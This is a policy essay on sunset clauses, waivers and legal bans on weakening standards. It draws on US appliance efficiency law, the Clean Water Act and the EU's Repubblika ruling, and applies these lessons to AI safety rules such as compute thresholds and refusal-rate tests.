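Many reviews never happen. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks their quality, has complained that departments often finish them late or not at all, and probably fewer than half have been completed. Missing a review has little immediate effect, because the regulation stays in force and people outside the department may not notice. ISO's five-yearly review of its standards is harder to skip because national members have to vote.

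A 1980 US law requires federal agencies to review rules that significantly affect many small businesses within ten years. In 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services reported that 85% of its regulations from before 1990 had never been edited, although officials may have reviewed some of them and left them unchanged. In January 2021 the department adopted a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless it reviewed them on time. Health groups and a California county sued, and the next administration withdrew the rule in 2022, before any regulations had expired.

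The department was trying to solve a real problem, but its solution would have made patients suffer for its own delays. Legislators could instead suspend an agency's power to relax a rule until it finishes the overdue review. This would give the agency a reason to finish the review while keeping the protection in place.

Reviews and sunsets can also work together. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* identifies reviews as central to whether expiry dates in emergency laws work. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether the Act's temporary powers should continue. In September 2020 MPs had 90 minutes to debate all of them together, and voted 330 to 24 to keep them. The decision may have been right in a pandemic, but 90 minutes was too short to examine each power.

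The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization* describes a proposal by Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker to make agencies' important powers lapse unless Congress regularly renews them. They argue that this would give Congress a reason to update old statutes. But agencies use the same powers to tighten safety rules as to loosen them, and the events of 2026 suggest that Congress can miss a renewal deadline even for a law that leaders of both parties want to keep.

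### Waivers in the SANDBOX Act bill

The main AI proposal with expiry dates, the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act*, applies them to exemptions. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the bill on 10 September 2025. It would let companies that develop or use AI request waivers from federal regulations that they think obstruct their work. In exchange, they would have to agree to reduce risks to consumers and safety, according to IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership*. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme. The bill had not moved beyond the Senate Commerce Committee when PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview* last recorded its status.

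Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The whole programme would end after 12 years, according to the bill tracker LegisTrack. If each renewal had an 80% chance of approval, about 41% of waivers would last the full ten years. If officials approved renewals routinely, with a 99% chance each time, about 96% would last that long, and the expiry date would give much less protection under the same legal text.

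Officials could also revoke a waiver early if the company broke its conditions or failed to reduce the risks. The bill places its expiry dates well in that the original regulation applies again if nobody acts.

However, according to LegisTrack, the bill also provides for Congress to consider repealing or amending the regulations that companies have had waived. A waiver that works well could then become a permanent change. This might be a justified correction, but the evidence for it would come from companies that volunteered for the programme and had a strong interest in its success. A few careful companies could operate safely without a rule that their less careful competitors still need, so many small repeals based on such companies' experience could add up to drift.

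### The April 2025 order on energy regulations

On 9 April 2025 President Trump ordered several agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy, to add expiry dates to regulations on energy production made under certain laws. Existing regulations would expire a year after the change took effect, and new ones would normally last no more than five years. An agency could extend a regulation any number of times, by up to five years each time, but only after inviting public comments on the regulation's costs and benefits and deciding that it was still worthwhile. The order did not apply to permitting systems that Congress had authorized by statute.

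The White House presented this as a way to clear out old rules that hold back energy production. Some energy regulations are surely outdated, and officials seldom look for them. But agencies would have to defend the useful rules along with the useless ones, all in about the same year. A protection that everyone thought worthwhile could then lapse because an agency was short of staff.

The order also shifts the burden of justification. An American agency that repeals a regulation must normally propose the repeal, take comments and explain its decision, and opponents can challenge that explanation in court. With an automatic expiry date, the agency could let the regulation lapse without explaining why it was no longer necessary. Opponents could argue that adding the date is an amendment that needs its own justification for each regulation. That argument would have a better chance when the agency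 adds the date than when the regulation expires years later, because by then there may be no new decision to challenge.

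## Legal bans on weakening a standard

A non-regression clause forbids relaxing a standard, whereas an expiry date allows the relaxation but restores the stricter rule after a time. US law has contained a non-regression clause for household appliances since 1987, and in 2004 a court used it to stop the Department of Energy from weakening a standard. The department is now trying to find a way to avoid the clause.

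### The wording of the appliance ban

The US Department of Energy sets efficiency standards for more than 60 categories of appliances and equipment under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. Under 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), the Secretary of Energy "may not prescribe any amended standard" that increases a covered product's maximum allowable energy use or decreases its minimum required energy efficiency. For showerheads, taps, toilets and urinals, the ban also covers increases in maximum allowable water use.

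The U.S. Code (2023) defines most of these standards as a minimum level of efficiency or a maximum quantity of energy, measured by an official test. As long as the test stays the same, anyone can compare two numbers to tell whether a new standard is weaker. The ban binds the Secretary but not Congress, which can weaken a standard by passing a law.

Congress added the ban after years of delay. It told the department in 1978 to set mandatory standards, but in 1983 the department decided that nine major products needed none. A court rejected that decision for eight of them. In 1987 Congress wrote the first standards into the Act, following a compromise between manufacturers and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. The department could raise these standards later, and since 2007 it has had to review each one about every six years.

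### The air conditioner case

The standard for central air conditioners uses the seasonal energy efficiency ratio (SEER), which is the cooling a unit delivers over a season divided by the electricity it uses. Congress had set a minimum of 10 for the most common type. On 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush became president, the department published a new minimum of 13, which manufacturers had to meet from January 2006. It then reversed course in three steps:

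- On 2 February 2001 it postponed the rule's effective date from 21 February to 23 April, without inviting comments.
- On 20 April it suspended the rule indefinitely, again without inviting comments, and said it would propose a minimum of 12. The manufacturers' trade association had asked for that level.
- On 23 May 2002, after a public hearing, it withdrew SEER 13 and adopted SEER 12. It also issued a definition under which the ban had not yet begun to apply.

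BuildingGreen's *Court Rules for Air Conditioner Efficiency* describes SEER 13 as saving 30% compared with SEER 10, and SEER 12 as saving 20%. Those figures are the gains in efficiency, but electricity use for the same amount of cooling falls by 23% (1 − 10/13) and 17% (1 − 10/12).

NRDC, consumer groups and ten state attorneys general challenged the change. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the ban applies as soon as the department publishes a standard. The Act sets deadlines for publication, counts manufacturers' preparation time from that date, and treats publication as the last step in making a standard.

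The department had argued that the ban began only when a standard's effective date had passed or the department had finished reconsidering it, whichever came later. The Second Circuit pointed out that the department controlled both events, so it could have put off the ban forever by postponing or reconsidering each new standard. The judges also rejected the claim that agencies have an inherent power to reconsider their final rules. A company that thinks a standard is too strict can challenge it in court within 60 days.

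The department would have lost even under its own reading of the law, because its February postponement was unlawful. It had skipped public comment because the effective date was close, which the judges called "an emergency of DOE's own making".

The ban made the case much simpler because the judges needed to know only that SEER 12 was lower than SEER 13 and that the department had already published 13. Otherwise, they would have had to decide whether SEER 12 was a reasonable balance of costs and savings, a question on which courts often defer to agencies.

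The choice of standard mattered less in practice than the dispute suggests. The US Energy Information Administration's *13 SEER Standard for Central Air Conditioners and Heat Pumps* projected that the stricter standard would cut total carbon dioxide emissions by only 1 million metric tons between 2003 and 2025, compared with SEER 12. It also projected that the stricter standard would reduce peak demand, which would favour coal plants over gas plants in later years.

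### The 2025 proposals

On 12 May 2025 the department announced 47 deregulatory actions, 24 of which concerned efficiency standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026). The press release cited the April order on expiry dates for energy regulations. Under a new policy, the department would eliminate any standard that the statute did not require. The Federal Register (2025) notice on ovens would leave only Congress's rule, which bans constantly burning pilot lights in gas ovens that have an electrical cord.

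The department's argument about the ban varied with the product:

- *External power supplies*, such as laptop adapters. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Standards for External Power Supplies* (2025) proposed returning to levels that Congress set in 2007. It argued that rescinding a whole rule is not prescribing an "amended standard", and that in any case the ban protects only the levels in the statute.
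- *Dehumidifiers.* The Department of Energy's *Rescinding in Part the Amended Energy Conservation Standards for Dehumidifiers* (2025) argued that the ban does not apply because dehumidifiers are missing from the Act's list of covered products.
- *Battery chargers.* The Department of Energy's *Rescinding the Efficiency Standards for Battery Chargers* (2025) asked the public whether the ban covers a product that is not on the list and has no minimum set by Congress.
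- *Compact washing machines.* The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Standards for Compact Residential Clothes Washers* (2025) argued that Congress had set standards only for standard-size machines, so the department had probably never had the authority to regulate smaller ones.

The claim that the ban protects only the levels set by statute matters most, because accepting it would let the department undo decades of increases. It would also have made SEER 12 lawful in 2002, since Congress's minimum was SEER 10. The department relied on a 1987 Senate report, which said new standards could not be lower than those in the legislation.

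In the Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *External Power Supplies Proposed Rollback Comments* (2025), seven groups replied that the Senate report was describing the first round of revisions, when no other standards existed. A House report from the same year as the Senate report described the ban as protecting any standard, "whether established in this Act or subsequently adopted". The groups also noted that Congress had expressly exempted the withdrawal of certain fast-track rules from the ban. Congress would not have needed this exemption if withdrawing a rule never counted as amending a standard.

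Dan Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, adds in Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) that the ban covers products for which Congress never set a level, so it cannot refer only to Congress's levels. Courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so the department must show that its reading is the best one. The critics seem to have the better argument on external power supplies. The department's argument about dehumidifiers is harder to dismiss because the Act's list leaves them out, even though Congress set standards for them elsewhere in the Act.

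### Congress and the courts up to December 2026

According to the Congressional Research Service, only two of the 24 actions had taken effect as final rules by late August 2026, and each ended regulation of a product category. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the department's new reading of the ban.

Standards have weakened in other ways. In 2025 Congress and the president revoked three recent increases in the standards for gas-fired instantaneous water heaters, walk-in coolers and freezers, and commercial refrigerators. They used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate reject a new regulation by simple majority after limited debate.

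Courts can also set a standard aside, and the ban gives no protection against an industry lawsuit that the department has little wish to defend. On 8 June 2026 the Supreme Court ordered a lower court to reconsider a challenge to standards for furnaces and water heaters, which the lower court had upheld (Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court revives gas industry fight over Biden efficiency regs*). According to Law360's *High Court Reopens Review Of DOE Furnace Efficiency Rules*, the reason was the administration's intention to revise the rules. In August another appeals court told the department to reconsider its 2024 rule on cookers (Farah (2026), in *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances*).

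On 24 February 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 4626, which would let the department revoke a standard in response to a petition, if it met a four-part test. The bill would also end the reviews held every six years. It has been with a Senate committee since. Under an earlier version, in a House committee report, a revoked standard would have continued to override state laws, so states could not have replaced it with their own.

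The Department of Energy can also leave standards where they are, which is a likely source of policy drift because the ban does not require standards to keep up with technology. In July 2026 the department proposed new procedures for setting future standards (*Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates*, 2026). An increase would generally have to save at least 10% of a product's energy use, or 2 quads over 30 years (a quad is about 1% of the energy the United States uses in a year). According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOE Proposes to Remove Environmental Considerations from its EPCA Process*, the department would also stop considering environmental impacts when choosing how strict a standard should be.

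### Discharge permits under the Clean Water Act

The Clean Water Act requires factories and sewage works to hold permits that limit what they discharge into rivers and lakes. A permit lasts no more than five years, so each renewal gives its holder a chance to ask for weaker limits. Since 1987 the Act has generally barred regulators from granting them, but it has several exceptions. The main ones apply if:

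- the holder has substantially altered the plant;
- new information would have justified a weaker limit at the time;
- the regulator made a technical mistake or misread the law when it set a limit by its own judgement;
- events outside the holder's control make the weaker limit necessary, and no reasonable remedy exists;
- the holder installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still could not meet the limit.

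Revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count as new information, so a regulator cannot loosen a limit simply by adopting a more lenient test. Even when an exception applies, the new limit must satisfy the national guidelines in force and must not cause the water to breach its quality standard.

Each renewal is measured against the previous permit, so when a regulator properly applies an exception, the weaker limit becomes the baseline for the next renewal. Several exceptions could add up. The floor is therefore important, because weakening a permit does not lower it.

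### The Repubblika ruling

In April 2021 the EU's Court of Justice derived a non-regression rule from the EU treaties, although no article states one. It reasoned that countries must respect the rule of law to join the EU, so they cannot reduce their protection of it afterwards. In particular, they must not adopt rules that would undermine the independence of their judges.

Repubblika, a Maltese association, had challenged the prime minister's power over judicial appointments. It used a Maltese procedure that lets anyone contest a law's validity without showing a personal interest. Malta won because a 2016 reform had created a committee to assess candidates, which left judges better protected than when the country joined the EU in 2004. Three months later, the court applied the principle in ruling that Poland's disciplinary system for judges broke EU law.

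The ruling leaves the baseline somewhat unclear. If Malta abolished the committee, its judges would have about as much protection as in 2004, so a court would find a reduction only if it compared the new law with the 2016 reform rather than with the position in 2004. The same uncertainty applies to the Energy Department's claim about statutory levels.

### What makes a ban enforceable

| | Appliance standards | Discharge permits | Judicial independence |
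|---|---|---|---|
| Level | A number from an official test | Usually an amount or concentration of a pollutant | No number; judges compare institutions |
| Baseline | The latest published standard, under the 2004 ruling | The previous permit | The law at accession, and possibly later improvements |
| Who can go to court | Anyone the rule adversely affects | The permit holder and people whom the discharge affects | The Commission, other member states, and private parties through national courts |
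| Exceptions | Very few, such as one for certain lamps | Several, with a floor | None stated |

A measurable level lets a judge find a breach without second-guessing experts. The baseline determines how much of the protection the ban covers, and it should not depend on a date the rule-maker can move. Somebody outside the agency must be able to sue, since the government will rarely sue itself. Narrow exceptions let regulators correct mistakes, but an exception for anything "reasonable" would restore the discretion the ban is supposed to remove.

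A computing threshold fits these conditions best of the measures in AI safety rules. If a law forbade regulators from raising the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, a court could recognize a breach immediately. The law would also have to fix what counts as training. A model that used 8 × 10^24 operations in pretraining and 4 × 10^24 in reinforcement learning is above the threshold, with a total of 1.2 × 10^25. If regulators stopped counting reinforcement learning, the model would fall below the threshold even though the number in the law had not changed.

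A test pass rate is just as easy to compare, but only while the test stays the same. Suppose a rule requires models to refuse 95% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. If the regulator switches to easier requests, the rule becomes weaker even though the pass rate is still 95%. To prevent this, appliance law requires that when a new test changes the measured results, the department run it on products that barely met the old standard and set the new standard at their average score. If AI models that had barely reached 95% refused 99% of the easier requests, the new pass rate would have to be 99%. This works less well if developers have trained their models on the old requests, because a high score may then reflect familiarity with the test.

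A phrase such as "acceptable risk" does not specify a level of risk, so a company could accept ten times as much as last year without changing the wording or breaching a ban on weakening it. *Repubblika* suggests that protecting the arrangements for deciding what is acceptable would partly solve this problem. A court could tell whether a rule-maker had removed an outside reviewer or a board vote, even if it could not measure the risk.

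AI rules often give no one the power to enforce a ban on weakening a standard. Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and private parties struggle to challenge EU acts directly. Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve its existing protections is part of a voluntary policy, so outsiders probably could not ask a court to enforce it.

### The objections to a ban

The oldest objection is that a ban locks in mistakes. Representative Joe Barton of Texas told the House in 1987 that officials would set some standards too high, and that these could "never be decreased". According to Supply House Times' *air conditioner standard set at 13 seer*, the air conditioner industry thought in 2004 that SEER 13 would raise prices by more than buyers in many states would save. It expected people to keep old, inefficient units and thought some poor or elderly people might go without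 cooling. If that had happened, the ban would have prevented the department from lowering the standard.

Forecasts of savings can be wrong. In 2016 the department estimated that the most efficient option for industrial pumps would save 0.38 quads over 30 years, but by 2021 it had cut the estimate to 0.25, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Farber replies that a ban encourages companies to look for cheaper ways to comply, because they cannot lobby the department for a lower standard. He also argues that technical progress tends to make efficiency standards easier to meet.

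That reply is weaker for AI because safeguards may become harder to build as models become more capable, whereas refrigerators do not become harder to insulate as they improve. A strict ban would also have required Anthropic to keep its sixfold safety buffer even if nobody could measure it.

A ban may also encourage rule-makers to start low. Suppose a strict rule brings a benefit of 10 a year if it is right and costs 20 a year if it is a mistake, and *p* is the chance that it is right. If the regulator can repeal a mistake after two years, the rule is worth adopting over ten years when

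100*p* > 40(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.29.

If a ban makes the mistake last all ten years, the condition becomes

100*p* > 200(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.67.

A regulator who was 50% sure would therefore adopt the rule if there were no ban on weakening it, and reject it if there were. However, the calculation assumes that nobody would repeal a good rule. If a later government might, the ban also makes the strict rule more valuable. The history of appliance standards does not establish whether a ban discourages regulators from adopting strict rules, since the department refused to set any standards for nine products four years before the ban existed.

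The third objection is that officials can avoid a ban by redefining what the standard covers. Federal law limits a showerhead to 2.5 gallons of water a minute. If each nozzle counts as a separate showerhead, a fitting with three nozzles can deliver 7.5 gallons. The Department of Energy's May 2025 list included rescinding its definition of a showerhead "to Unleash Better Shower Pressure". In 2019 the department narrowed its definition of an ordinary light bulb, which kept many bulbs outside the standards. States argued in *GSL Definition State Brief* that the ban prohibited this. The next administration restored the broader definition in 2022. A ban therefore needs to cover definitions and test methods as well as the numerical limit.

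### Equivalent substitutes and the full original procedure

A law could instead let rule-makers weaken a requirement if they replace it with something that protects people equally well. The Clean Water Act does this in a limited way. Regulators can sometimes divide a river's permitted pollution differently among dischargers, but only if the total falls. For example, if one factory's limit rises from 60 to 70 kilograms a day and another's falls from 40 to 25, the total falls from 100 to 95. Regulators cannot count a cut that the second factory had to make anyway.

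Such trades work because kilograms of the same pollutant can be added. AI safeguards have no common unit, and the EU AI Act leaves the comparison largely to the Commission. A substitute would be easier to accept if an independent body tested both safeguards against the same attacks and published the results before the old safeguard was withdrawn.

The other option is to let rule-makers strengthen a rule by a light procedure but require the full original procedure to weaken it. Appliance law already works roughly like this, because the department can raise a standard by regulation but only Congress can deliberately lower one. People can still correct mistakes, but they have to do so openly. The full procedure must not have a shortcut, however. Congress passed the three revocations of 2025 by a faster route than it uses for ordinary laws.

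A ban on weakening also requires someone to decide which changes count as weakening. This is easy when the change is to a number, but hard when a rewrite removes some duties and adds others, as version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did. A rule-maker that decides alone can call a weakening a clarification and use the light procedure. It would be safer to send every deletion or loosening through the full procedure unless an outside body agreed that no protection was lost. This would delay some harmless corrections, whereas a ban might prevent them.
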